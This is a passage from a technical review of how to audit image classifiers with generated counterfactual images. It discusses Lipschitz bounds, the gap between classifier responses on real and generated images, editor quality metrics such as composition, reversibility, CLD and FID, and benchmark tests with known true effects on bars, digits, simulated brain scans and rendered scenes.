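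Training can make this overestimate worse. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and tracked an upper bound on L and a lower bound measured on 200,000 images. The trends fitted from epoch 60 onwards imply that the upper bound grew about 19-fold by the end, while the lower bound grew by about 22%.

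*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives formulas for tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant, without the computationally heavy optimisation that earlier methods needed. But even a tighter bound cannot be lower than the true constant, and networks that use attention, as many current image classifiers do, may not have a finite constant. Developers can design networks to have a small constant, but an auditor has to work with the classifier she is given. She would also still need to estimate W without having the true images.

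### Why easy detection does not prove a large gap

Both guarantees are weak for ordinary classifiers, but that doesn't mean the gap is large. Odunlami and colleagues show how large it can be in the worst case. They trained a two-class classifier on generated images with correct labels and real photographs with reversed labels. It misclassified at most 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of real ones. If the errors were split evenly between the classes, an auditor who measured the effect of the class itself would get about +0.99 on generated images and −0.99 on real ones.

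That classifier was trained to fail, and Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce one like it. They also trained networks with 90 different architectures only on generated images, all correctly labelled. For each generator, networks with higher error on generated images tended to have higher error on real ones too. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real ones.

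The correlation is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the gaps were small. If every network's error rate were 10 percentage points higher on real photographs than on generated images, the correlation would be perfect despite the gap. In addition, these networks were trained on generated images, whereas audited classifiers are usually trained on photographs.

A classifier can treat generated images like real ones even when a detector can tell them apart, because the detector looks for any difference between them, while the audited classifier responds only to some. Suppose a generator always sets the bottom right pixel to the same unusual colour. A detector that checks this pixel is always right, so the total variation distance is 1. If everything else is correct, a classifier that ignores the pixel has a gap of zero.

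The gap depends on the classifier's internal features, the numbers its layers compute from the image and use to produce its output. If these have the same distribution for true and generated images, the gap is zero, however much the pixels differ. You and colleagues also tried detectors that applied a simple linear rule to features from networks trained for other purposes. On the U-ViT images, where ResNet-50 had been right 99.95% of the time, accuracy was 91.65% with features from one network (MAE) and 77.38% with features from another (MoCo v3). Some of the evidence was therefore missing from these features or harder to extract. But an accuracy of 77.38% still implies a distance of at least 0.55 between the features of real and generated images, so a classifier that used them could have a large gap.

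The direction of a mismatch matters as well as its size. In a two-dimensional experiment, Odunlami and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic points that they gradually moved away from the real ones. When they moved the points across the boundary between the two classes, the error on real points rose steeply to the level of random guessing. When they moved them along the boundary, the median error stayed well below that level even after the synthetic and real points had stopped overlapping. This experiment concerns training, but the kind of mismatch matters in an audit too. A change in skin texture may have no effect on a classifier that uses the outline of the face and a large effect on one that uses texture.

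### What the generator has to get right

A generator has to reproduce the properties that the audited classifier uses, and any remaining errors must change the classifier's mean output equally for both attribute values. It can meet both requirements even if some detectors identify its images as synthetic. The traces it leaves on every image may meet the second requirement, at least approximately, but flaws that come with the attribute, such as badly drawn eyeglass frames, do not.

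These conditions depend on the classifier, so a generator that works for one may fail for another, or for a later version of the same one. They also depend on the group. If b₁ − b₀ is +0.06 for women and −0.06 for men, the estimated average effect over equal numbers of women and men is exact, but the estimate for each group is wrong. Finding out how large the gaps are in practice requires direct comparisons on real and generated images.

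How much error an auditor can accept depends on the size of the effect she is measuring. If b₁ − b₀ could be anywhere between −0.05 and +0.05, an estimate of 0.30 still shows that the classifier relies on the attribute, but an estimate of 0.03 doesn't show whether the attribute raises or lowers the output.

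## Checking the generated images

An auditor who has altered a woman's chest X-ray to look like a man's cannot compare the result with a real X-ray of her as a man, because none exists. But the auditor knows some properties that such an X-ray would have, and can check whether the generated image has them.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, turned three such properties into measurements. They started from axioms that Galles and Pearl published in 1998 and that hold in every causal model. Let F(x, a, a′) be the image an editor produces from image x when the attributes change from a to a′. Then

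composition = d(x, F(x, a, a))

effectiveness for attribute k = dₖ(Pₖ(F(x, a, a′)), a′ₖ)

reversibility = d(x, F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a))

Composition is the distance d between the original image and the result of a null edit, and should be zero. Effectiveness compares the requested value of an attribute with the value that a predictor Pₖ gives for the edited image. For attributes such as eyeglasses, researchers usually report the predictor's accuracy or F1 score, so higher is better. Reversibility is the distance between the original and an image that has been edited and then changed back.

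Monteiro and colleagues tried these measurements on coloured handwritten digits. The table shows the results when the colours were independent of the digits, with distances measured in pixels.

| | Composition | Reversibility | Requested digit recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input returned unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| VAE without its encoder | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| VAE | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |
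| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% |

No single score is enough to choose an editor. A program that returns every image unchanged has perfect composition and reversibility, but it produces the right digit only about as often as chance. A VAE without its encoder doesn't use the original image and generates a new digit, so it scores well on effectiveness but badly on composition and reversibility.

### Null edits

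A single null edit can lose details too small to notice, so Monteiro and colleagues also repeated the edit, feeding each result back into the editor. After ten rounds, the distance between the VAE's image and the original grew from 5.98 to 17.36, close to the distance of 19.04 for an unrelated digit. Typical signs of failure are blur, a drifting background and a gradually changing face.

The result depends on the distance measure. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) used a VAE to make repeated null edits to celebrity portraits. Between the first round and the tenth, the portraits got blurrier, but their pixel distance from the originals fell slightly, from 127.8 to 123.4. LPIPS, which measures visible difference, rose from 0.295 to 0.424.

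Measuring how null edits change the audited classifier's output is also useful for an audit. A null edit leaves the attribute values unchanged, so the correct result is the original photograph. If the classifier's mean output is 0.62 on the originals and 0.58 on the null edits, the response gap for those attribute values is −0.04.

A null edit can also change an image for a harmless reason. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (Wu, McConnell and Iriondo, 2024) describes a portrait labelled "not smiling" in which the person is halfway to a smile. Their model's null edit made the face fit the label better. The label was too coarse, but the difference still counts as an error under composition.

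Good composition doesn't show that an editor can change anything, or that it keeps the rest of the image when it does. Some editors, like the flow method described earlier, pass this check by design. The check can also tell us little when the attributes determine the whole image. Monteiro and colleagues tested a VAE on computer-drawn shapes whose six labelled attributes fixed every pixel, and its distance was 1.62 after both one null edit and ten. The model could redraw the image from the labels alone, so the test didn't show whether it could preserve unlabelled details.

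### Predicting the new attribute

If an auditor asks for eyeglasses and the predictor still detects none, the edit has failed. Edits often score better on this test when the editor keeps less of the original image. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles with a model that had 42 layers of latent variables. When they kept the latents from all 42 layers, the F1 score for smiling was 0.85, and a null edit, which requests no change, changed the image by 3.7. When they kept the latents from only 8 layers, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but a null edit changed the image by 20.9.

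A high score therefore doesn't show that the editor preserved the person. Wu and colleagues tested this on digits for which a program can compute the true counterfactual. After edits to stroke thickness, a model by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues and a simple version of Wu and colleagues' own method had almost the same thickness error (0.31 and 0.32). But the first model's mean squared error, measured against the true counterfactuals, was more than three times as high (0.0220 against 0.0067).

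The predictor can be wrong as well. Suppose women in the training photographs usually have long hair, and both the attribute predictor and the audited classifier learned to use hair length as a sign of gender. An auditor asks for a change of gender, but the generator changes only the hair. The predicted gender and the classifier's score both change, so the auditor attributes the effect of hair length to gender. Training the predictor on different photographs helps only if those photographs do not contain the same correlation.

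Monteiro and colleagues measured this effect with digits whose colour depended on the digit in 99% of the training images. A digit predictor trained on these images was 90.7% accurate on a test set without the correlation, compared with 99.2% for one trained on uncorrelated images. Resampling the training images to make digit and colour independent raised accuracy to 96.7%, but resampling works only if every combination of digit and colour occurs at least occasionally. The biased predictors hardly changed the ranking of the generators in this experiment, but an attribute predictor ranked two generators in the wrong order in a test described in the next section.

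A low score is ambiguous too. When Melistas and colleagues edited age in celebrity portraits, the F1 score for baldness was about 0.02 for all three generators they tested, which they attribute to the small number of bald people in the training data. The score alone doesn't show whether the generators drew the wrong hair or the predictor failed to recognise baldness. Running the predictor on real photographs with the same mix of attributes would help to distinguish these explanations.

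The auditor should also run predictors for the attributes she meant to leave unchanged. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) tested models by changing the volume of one brain region at a time. For four of the regions, every model made larger errors in the volumes that should have stayed the same than in the target region's volume. Measuring effectiveness only on the target region would have missed these errors.

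### Editing back

Making an edit and then reversing it can reveal damage that a null edit does not cause. For example, if adding a beard also changes the shape of the jaw, the jaw may stay changed after the beard is removed.

However, some edits destroy information. A face mask hides the mouth, so several different faces could be correct results of removing the mask. The original is only one of them, so a large distance from it would not prove that the first edit was wrong. Melistas and colleagues left reversibility out of their benchmark because the edits they used cannot always be undone. For guided diffusion models, Xia and colleagues reported reversibility but left out composition, which they consider ill-defined when guidance exaggerates the requested attributes.

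An edit can also be reversible and still be wrong. Suppose adding eyeglasses makes every face look ten years older, and removing them makes it look ten years younger. Adding and then removing the eyeglasses restores the original exactly, but an auditor who used the images with added eyeglasses would measure the combined effect of eyeglasses and age.

An editor could score perfectly on all three measurements and still produce the wrong counterfactual. In the earlier example of two causal models that fit the same X-rays, one model turned a woman with an unusually large heart into a man with an unusually small one. An editor that followed that model would score perfectly, because a null edit would change nothing, the edited patient would be male, and changing the sex back would restore her large heart. The axioms rule out editors that contradict every causal model, but not editors that match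 an incorrect one.

### Minimality and realism

Melistas and colleagues added two more measurements. Minimality concerns whether an edit changed more than it had to. Their score, Counterfactual Latent Divergence (CLD), uses distances in the latent space of a separate VAE. Let D be the distance from the original to the edited image, S the distance from the original to a random real image with the old attribute value, and S′ the same for the new value. Then

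CLD = log(w₁ × e^P(S′ ≤ D) + w₂ × e^P(S ≥ D))

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and lower scores are better. The first probability is high when the edit moved the image too far, and the second when it barely moved.

The choice of weights can change which image gets the better CLD score. Correctly adding eyeglasses to a face may leave it closer to the original than 95% of other people without eyeglasses are, and closer than everyone with them. With both weights at 0.5, this edit scores 0.58. Replacing the face with that of a typical stranger in eyeglasses, so that both probabilities are 0.5, gives a better score of 0.50. With w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1, the correct edit scores better, at 0.15 compared with 0.50 for the stranger. Melistas and colleagues chose weights according to how much each attribute changes an image, which is sensible but makes the score depend on their judgement. CLD also measures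 only how far an image moved, so it cannot show whether the eyeglasses or the hair changed.

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, converts each image into a list of features. With m₁ and C₁ for the mean and covariance of these features over real images, and m₂ and C₂ for generated ones,

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

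where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A high FID can come from blur, distorted objects or a lack of variety.

In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan tested which of these differences affect the Fréchet distance. They made pairs of synthetic faces that differed in approximately one attribute, then measured the distance between sets with different proportions of faces that had the attribute. With Inception features, the distance was most sensitive to hats and hardly changed with wrinkles or frowns. They also blurred parts of real portraits. Heavily blurring the eyes had little effect on the distance with Inception features, but a clear effect with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The distance was much more sensitive to hair length with features from a network trained to predict race, age and gender than with features from one trained to recognise individuals.

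Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend CLIP for judging face generators because it responded to everything they changed. For an audit, the audited classifier's own features are at least as relevant, because they determine its output. Even a low Fréchet distance in those features doesn't guarantee that the classifier treats generated images like real ones, since two sets of features can share a mean and covariance but differ in other ways.

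Comparing edited images with the whole collection of photographs can also penalize correct edits. If 10% of the photographs show eyeglasses and the auditor adds them to everyone, even perfect images must differ from the collection. A generator that failed to add some of the eyeglasses could get a better FID.

FID can also be insensitive to a small edit in a large image. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to replace lesions in mammograms with healthy tissue, leaving the pixels outside a box around each lesion unchanged. FID against real healthy mammograms was 10.1 for whole images but 37.7 for the boxes alone. Scores for different image sizes are not strictly comparable, but only the score for the boxes is based mainly on pixels that the model generated.

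### How three kinds of generator compared

Melistas and colleagues used these measurements in 2024 to compare a VAE, a hierarchical VAE (HVAE) and a GAN on handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and brain scans. The table gives some of their main results. Its portrait results come from a test with only two attributes, smiling and eyeglasses.

| | VAE | HVAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: pixel distance after 1 null edit | 2.60 | 0.44 | 3.81 |
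| Digits: pixel distance after 10 null edits | 7.70 | 1.55 | 11.70 |
| Digits: requested digit recognised | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Portraits: LPIPS after 1 null edit | 0.295 | 0.063 | 0.290 |
| Portraits: FID | 66.4 | 22.0 | 31.6 |
| Brain scans: LPIPS after 1 null edit | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
| Brain scans: error in ventricle volume after editing it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Brain scans: FID | 278.2 | 74.7 | 113.7 |

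The HVAE scored best on every row of the table. Its portraits did not at first reflect the requested attributes, so Melistas and colleagues trained it further with attribute predictors, and used different predictors to score it. But in a harder test with age, gender, beards and baldness, the GAN's portraits had a better FID than the HVAE's, although the GAN altered faces and backgrounds more. CLD scores differed little between the models. On brain scans they ranged only from 0.347 to 0.353, despite the large differences in the table.

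The main portrait comparison used images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, and the HVAE failed when Melistas and colleagues tried 256 × 256. They had only preliminary results for diffusion models. *Causal-Adapter* has since applied the same measurements to a diffusion model and reported the much lower null-edit LPIPS and FID given earlier. The HVAE still had the best composition in the 2025 comparison on three-dimensional brain scans, where it preserved the image well even after ten null edits.

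### Discarding failed edits

These averages describe a generator, but an auditor can also check each image and discard the failures. In *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied 19 attributes to each of 4,800 generated faces, making 91,200 edits. They removed distorted faces with a detector, then used GPT-4o and an age estimator to check which attributes had changed. An edit passed only if it added the requested attribute and changed no unrelated ones. In total, 15,542 edits (17%) passed.

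They then asked human annotators to mark which attributes were present in each image of 751 surviving pairs, which face looked younger, and whether both images showed the same person. Of these pairs, 564 (75%) had no distortion and the approval of at least one annotator. That standard is lenient, and a second round of ratings could only raise the total because it covered only pairs that had failed the first.

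Approval rates varied by attribute and group. Annotators accepted all five thick beards on East Asian men and none of the five on East Asian women. They accepted four of the five edits that made Indian women look young, but none of those for Indian men. Ramesh and colleagues left out the 24 combinations of attribute and group with approval below 50%. This avoids using poor edits, but an average over the remaining combinations no longer covers every group for every attribute.

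Uneven filtering can bias an estimate even if every remaining image is perfect. In an earlier example, eyeglasses raised a classifier's output by 0.20 for young faces and 0.02 for older ones. With equal numbers of each, the true average effect is 0.11. If 80% of the edits pass for young faces and 20% for older ones, the average over the remaining pairs is

0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164

Weighting the two groups equally again gives 0.11, but weighting cannot correct for selection within a group. If the attribute predictor misses thin frames, the filter keeps mostly thick ones, and the estimate describes the effect of conspicuous eyeglasses. An auditor should therefore report the pass rate for each group and discard both images of a failed pair, so that the two sides still contain the same people.

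Another option is to regenerate images that fail inspection. In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to insert objects such as ladders and dogs into 29 driving scenes. When an edit failed, they generated a new one from the original scene. This can keep difficult scenes in the sample, although the final images are still the versions that passed inspection.

### Human ratings

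People can judge things that the automatic scores miss, such as whether an object casts a plausible shadow. If raters don't know which images are real, their scores for the real images also provide a baseline. Tang and colleagues had raters blindly score 250 generated scenes and 75 real ones. Mean realism was 4.31 out of 5 for the generated scenes and 4.58 for the real ones, while mean plausibility was 4.47 and 4.63. Most edits looked convincing, but the generated scenes averaged lower on both measures.

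Garcia and colleagues asked a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience to rate 70 edited mammograms and 30 real healthy ones without knowing which were which. Both kinds often scored only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, and the edited ones scored slightly lower. The radiologist also complained of low contrast and incomplete views in the original collection. Because the real images often scored poorly, the similar scores are weak evidence that the edits were good.

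Six other radiologists reviewed 100 edited mammograms and tended to give lower ratings when the replaced area was larger. If an audit finds that removing large lesions changes a classifier's score more than removing small ones, some of the difference may therefore come from worse inpainting.

These ratings don't show that a classifier responds to generated images as it does to real ones, because networks can pick up traces that people miss. Garcia and colleagues did not compare their classifiers' predictions on the original and edited mammograms. Even that comparison would have mixed the effect of removing a lesion with the effect of the inpainting. An auditor could separate the two by inpainting a box in a healthy mammogram, where the classifier's output should stay the same.

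### What each check catches and misses

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Blur, lost details and drift after a null edit | Editors that change nothing; damage that occurs only when an attribute changes |
| Effectiveness | Edits that do not produce the requested attribute | Loss of the person's other features; shortcuts in the predictor |
| Predictors for the other attributes | Unintended changes to labelled attributes | Changes to anything without a predictor |
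| Reversibility | Damage that remains after editing back | Editors that change nothing; unwanted changes that the second edit undoes |
| Minimality (CLD) | Images that moved too far or hardly at all | Which attribute changed; results depend on the weights |
| Realism (FID) | Differences from real images in the mean and covariance of the chosen features | Flaws those features do not register; small edits in large images; a wrong mix of attributes |
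| Human ratings of attributes | Failed edits, visible side effects and changes of identity | Details that annotators overlook |
| Blind ratings of realism | Flaws that people can see | Flaws that only a classifier responds to |

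## Tests in which the true effect is known

To measure how far an estimated effect is from the true one, researchers need images in which they can change an attribute exactly, such as pictures drawn by their own program. They run a classifier on the images before and after the change to get the true effect. They then estimate the effect with a generator that has learned only from the images, and compare the two numbers. Realism scores and human ratings cannot measure this error.

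### Bars, pasted objects and digits

Goyal and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of this kind in 2019, using three sets of images.

In the first set, each image shows one bar. The classifier, a small three-layer network, has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The attribute is the bar's colour, red or green. In the most biased version, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars are red. To find the true effect, the researchers flipped the colour of every test bar and left its position and width unchanged.

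For the second set, they pasted a cut-out of one object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these scenes because the two are easy to confuse. With pairs of scenes that were easier to tell apart, classifiers tended to ignore the object, and the true effect was zero.

The third set contains handwritten digits, with a typical colour for each digit. A number σ sets how much the colours vary, so a low σ means a strong link between digit and colour. Because this classifier has ten categories, the researchers averaged the absolute change in probability over all ten. This measure cannot exceed 0.2, since even moving all the probability from one digit to another changes only two of the ten values, each by 1.

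The table compares the true effects with Dec-CaCE, which uses two generated images, and EncDec-CaCE, which uses a real image and a generated one. The last column shows the plain difference between images that happen to have the attribute and those that do not.

| Images | Bias | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
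| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Objects | 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| Objects | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| Objects | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Objects | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |
| Digits | σ = 0.02 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
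| Digits | σ = 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.118 |

The percentages are the shares of horizontal and vertical bars that were red, and the shares of bathrooms and showers that contained the object. On bars and objects, Dec-CaCE was off by 0.01 to 0.06, while the observed difference was off by 0.10 to 0.50. In the first row, the classifier ignored colour completely, but an auditor using the observed difference would have reported an effect of 0.21.

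Better generators also gave more accurate estimates. On the digits, a VAE with a convolutional encoder, a type of network designed for images, gave estimates 8% to 49% closer to the truth than one with a simpler encoder.

However, these conditions were favourable, because the class was the only thing correlated with the attribute and the VAE received a label for it. The results show that a generator can remove confounding when every confounder is labelled, which is rarely the case for photographs.

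### TCAV

Goyal and colleagues also tested an earlier method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV looks for a direction in a network's internal activations that separates images with an attribute from images without it. Its score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for the class.

TCAV gave the colour of the bars a score of 0.76 in the first row of the table, where the true effect was zero, and 1.00 where the true effect was 0.58. TCAV's direction can pick up anything correlated with the attribute, which here was the bars' orientation. The score also cannot measure the size of an effect, because it is a share in which a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

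A later method suggests that internal activations are still useful. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, kept TCAV's use of a direction in the activations but measured how strongly the output changes along it. They used pictures of simple shapes to train a model that takes both text and images, then changed features such as colour and shape to get the true effects. Their scores correlated with these effects at 0.53, but the method failed for features involving an object's position.

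They then reversed a correlation, so that a feature that went with one label in training went with the other in the test images. Their method got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between features and outputs. An auditor with access to a model's internals could use such scores to choose which attributes to test properly, but a correlation of 0.53 is too weak for the scores to replace the test.

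### Why the estimates from real images were too low

In the most biased tests with bars and objects, EncDec-CaCE was about half the true effect. Goyal and colleagues do not explain why, so the reasons suggested here are inferences.

The generator's response gaps cannot explain EncDec-CaCE's errors if the gaps were the same for both estimators. With 99% / 1% bars, Dec-CaCE was too high by 0.01. If the test bars were split evenly between the two colours, the formula given earlier for EncDec-CaCE would predict half that error, +0.005, but the actual error was −0.28. For the objects, the same reasoning predicts an error of about −0.02, but the actual error was −0.35.

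More likely, the encoder stored the original colour or object in the latent vector. The decoder would then receive a green label and a latent vector that still indicated red, and might change the bar only partly. Random latent vectors may fall in regions where the label has more influence.

Edits may also have worked better in one direction than the other. If the VAE could remove an object but not add one, and half the photographs needed each edit, the estimate would be about half the true effect. This could also explain why the shortfall varied so much. With 99% / 50% bars the estimate was 0.04 instead of 0.39, but with 99% / 50% objects it was 0.291 instead of 0.328.

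On the digits, EncDec-CaCE was slightly too high instead of too low. Taking absolute values may have contributed, because any random change in the output then increases the estimate.

An auditor who sees such a shortfall can replace each real photograph with a null edit. If the estimate rises to match Dec-CaCE, the shortfall came from comparing real images with generated ones. If it stays low, the counterfactual images probably do not show enough of the requested change.

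### Faces and StarGAN

Goyal and colleagues could not change the portraits exactly in their experiment on blond hair and gender, so they used another generator, StarGAN, to produce reference values. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the classifier's training set had blond hair, the reference value was 0.523. Dec-CaCE gave 0.585 and EncDec-CaCE gave 0.513, while the observed difference was 0.752.

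EncDec-CaCE was within 0.01 of the reference in all five versions of this test, but this shows only that two generators gave similar results. If both added make-up along with blond hair, for example, their results could match closely and both be wrong. The researchers also used the EncDec-CaCE method to compute the reference, comparing each real portrait with StarGAN's edit of it. EncDec-CaCE gave values far below the true effect on bars and objects, so the higher Dec-CaCE values for faces may be closer to the true effect.

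### Checks with an expected answer

Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests for images without a known effect. In the first, the auditor treats the class label itself as the attribute. Changing a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on any competent digit classifier. The average effect was 0.152, fairly close to the maximum of 0.2.

In the second test, the auditor gives a random half of the images a dummy attribute. A classifier has no reason to use this attribute, so its effect should be zero. The estimated effect was 0.003.

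A generator that fails either test is probably unsuitable, but Goyal and colleagues warn that passing both does not make an estimate correct. The dummy attribute is unrelated to everything else in the images, so a test using it cannot detect a generator that adds a bicycle whenever it adds a car. The bars with a 60% / 40% split test for this better, because colour was correlated with the class but the classifier ignored it.

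Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found that a test's results also depend on which harmless change is used for comparison. He tested whether edits such as a new background changed a classifier's score more than irrelevant pixel changes did. The test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, which performed the same kind of operation without changing the attribute, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When he compared edits with placebos instead, the test flagged none. He made this change after seeing the first result, so the improvement needs confirmation on new data.

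In an audit of how eyeglasses affect a classifier's score, a placebo edit would replace one pair with a similar pair. If this changes the score about as much as adding eyeglasses does, the classifier may be reacting to the editing.

### Simulated brain scans

*Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* (Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about how classifiers treat nearly correct images. It uses a program called SimBA, which deforms a standard brain scan to create an imaginary patient with an individual anatomy. SimBA can then add a small deformation to one region. Because it can produce the same patient with and without this second deformation, the true counterfactual is known exactly.

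Stanley and colleagues simulated brain scans of 2,002 patients and took one 192 × 192 pixel slice from each. The attribute was a deformation in the right postcentral gyrus, a strip of the brain's surface. They trained two generators to add it: a hierarchical VAE (HVAE) and MACAW, which builds a causal model into a normalizing flow.

Let z be the true change, the scan with the deformation minus the scan without it, and let z̃ be the change that the generator made. Both are lists of 36,864 pixel differences. The researchers split the generator's change into two parts:

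effectiveness E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²

amplification A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E × ‖z‖)²)

E measures how much of the true change the generator made, and A measures the size of everything else it changed. A perfect edit has E = 1 and A = 0. For an invented image with only two pixels, suppose the true change is (10, 0) and the generator's is (9, 2). Then E is 90 / 100 = 0.9, and A is √(85 − 81) = 2. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the generated image and the true counterfactual is

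√(((E − 1) × ‖z‖)² + A²)

which is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, in this example.

Most of the HVAE's scans had an effectiveness near 1. MACAW's scans varied more in effectiveness, and MACAW changed more of the rest of the brain, especially in patients with unusual anatomy. In one published example, the distance from the true counterfactual was 203.20 for MACAW and 85.71 for the HVAE.

Stanley and colleagues also trained an attribute predictor on the simulated scans to detect the deformation. It gave the opposite ranking:

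| Scans with the deformation added | Accepted by the predictor | Comparison with the true scans |
|---|---|---|
| True counterfactuals | 100% | Identical |
| MACAW | 98.0% | Effectiveness varied; more unwanted changes |
| HVAE | 83.9% | Effectiveness mostly near 1; fewer unwanted changes |

Some of the HVAE's scans did have too little deformation, so the predictor correctly rejected them. But it also rejected some scans with an effectiveness at or near 1. The predictor had detected the deformation in every true scan, so a missing deformation cannot explain these rejections. Small remaining differences in the pixels must have changed its output.

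An attribute predictor is an ordinary image classifier, so the same thing can happen to the classifier in an audit. Suppose an auditor measured how the deformation affects this predictor's decisions, and the predictor rejected every scan without the deformation. The true effect would be 1.00. MACAW's scans would give an estimate of 0.98, while the HVAE's would give 0.839, even though the HVAE's images are more accurate.

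This does not make MACAW the better choice in general. Most of its unwanted changes seem not to have affected the predictor, but they might affect a classifier that uses other parts of the brain. Stanley and colleagues do not count the rejected scans with an effectiveness near 1 or identify what caused the rejections. One of the HVAE's scans contained a faulty pixel, but the predictor still accepted it with a score of 0.999.

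The two measures treat every unwanted change as perpendicular to z, so an error that lies along z counts as effectiveness. The paper's peer reviewers objected that the measures require a true counterfactual, and one asked how failures on simulated scans could predict failures on other data. Stanley and colleagues replied that the method is meant for finding faults early in development. They also reported similar results when the generators removed the deformation instead of adding it.

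*A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to SimBA that allows more demanding tests. The framework simulates whole three-dimensional scans in which a chosen variable, such as age, sets the volume of one or more brain regions. The volumes differed from their targets by 0.3% to 2.66% on average. The researchers have used the scans to test programs that look for causal relationships, but not yet generators of counterfactual images.

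### Rendered scenes

Computer graphics can provide exact pairs for a wider range of scenes. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) compares generated counterfactuals with true images from simulated scenes. Its method had the smallest pixel error in seven of eight comparisons, but its error was 57.9% higher than a competitor's on images of a seesaw. The paper explains that pixel error combines mistakes in drawing the image with mistakes about the effect of the intervention. A sharp picture of the seesaw tilting the wrong way could therefore score better than a blurred picture of the correct tilt.

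Even with rendered scenes, researchers may use an attribute predictor to score the results. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) does this on CANDLE, a set of 12,546 rendered images with labels for properties such as the object's shape and the direction of the light. The predictor's average accuracy was only 0.82 on the original test images, so a low score could be due to the predictor's errors.

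The images treated as true in a test may also contain traces of editing. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) uses 500 rendered scenes, each with one correct image and ten counterfactual ones, such as an image where a shadow comes from a different light. The researchers warn that combining parts of two renderings can leave halos at the edges or small changes in colour, so they inspect the differences between the images and report results separately for each method of construction. If a classifier reacts to such a halo, the effect taken as true is wrong too.

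### From controlled edits to photographs

Recolouring a bar or pasting an object in a fixed place is much easier than changing someone's age, because the edit affects a known set of pixels and the generator is trained on thousands of examples of the same change. A generator that fails such a test is unlikely to do better on photographs, but passing is only weak evidence that it can change attributes that affect the whole image.

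Alavi's experiments show how much exact and generated edits of the same pictures can differ. He used photographs of birds that researchers had cut out and pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so he could replace the background exactly. He also had a text-guided editor make the same change with inpainting, and used a vision-language model to discard edits it classified as failed. Across his datasets, at most 0.3% of the generated edits damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check had changed the background.

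If the failed edits had no effect on a classifier, an audit with these images would find only 14% to 43% of the true effect. A true effect of 0.50 would appear as 0.07 to 0.22. Alavi instead used the edits to train classifiers to rely less on backgrounds. Accuracy in the group where a classifier did worst was 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.0% with generated edits and 93.5% with exact edits. He generated the edits with a Stable Diffusion inpainting model, and newer editors may fail less often.

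*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* reports that, in the X-ray experiment described earlier, changing the direction of the X-ray flipped 11% of decisions for the classifier with no planted correlation and 47% for the one with the strongest planted correlation. Nobody knows what the flip rates would have been with true counterfactual X-rays, so the experiment cannot show whether 47% is accurate.

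For some attributes, real images come close to a true counterfactual. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) compares edited images of the retina with later images of the same eye, to test whether the edit changes the image in the same direction as the disease did. The match is only approximate, because the patient has aged and the lighting may differ. Stanley and colleagues suggest using scans of people who have travelled between hospitals, which show the same brain on different machines. An auditor could use these real scans to measure the effect of the scanner, then check whether generated images show the same effect. Attributes such as a patient's sex or skin tone have no comparable pairs.

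## What adversarial learning shows about generated inputs

Even without true counterfactuals, an auditor can check whether a classifier mislabels generated images that a person would label correctly. Researchers in adversarial learning, the study of how to fool trained models and how to prevent it, have found many such images. But they searched for them deliberately, whereas an audit averages over images that nobody selected.

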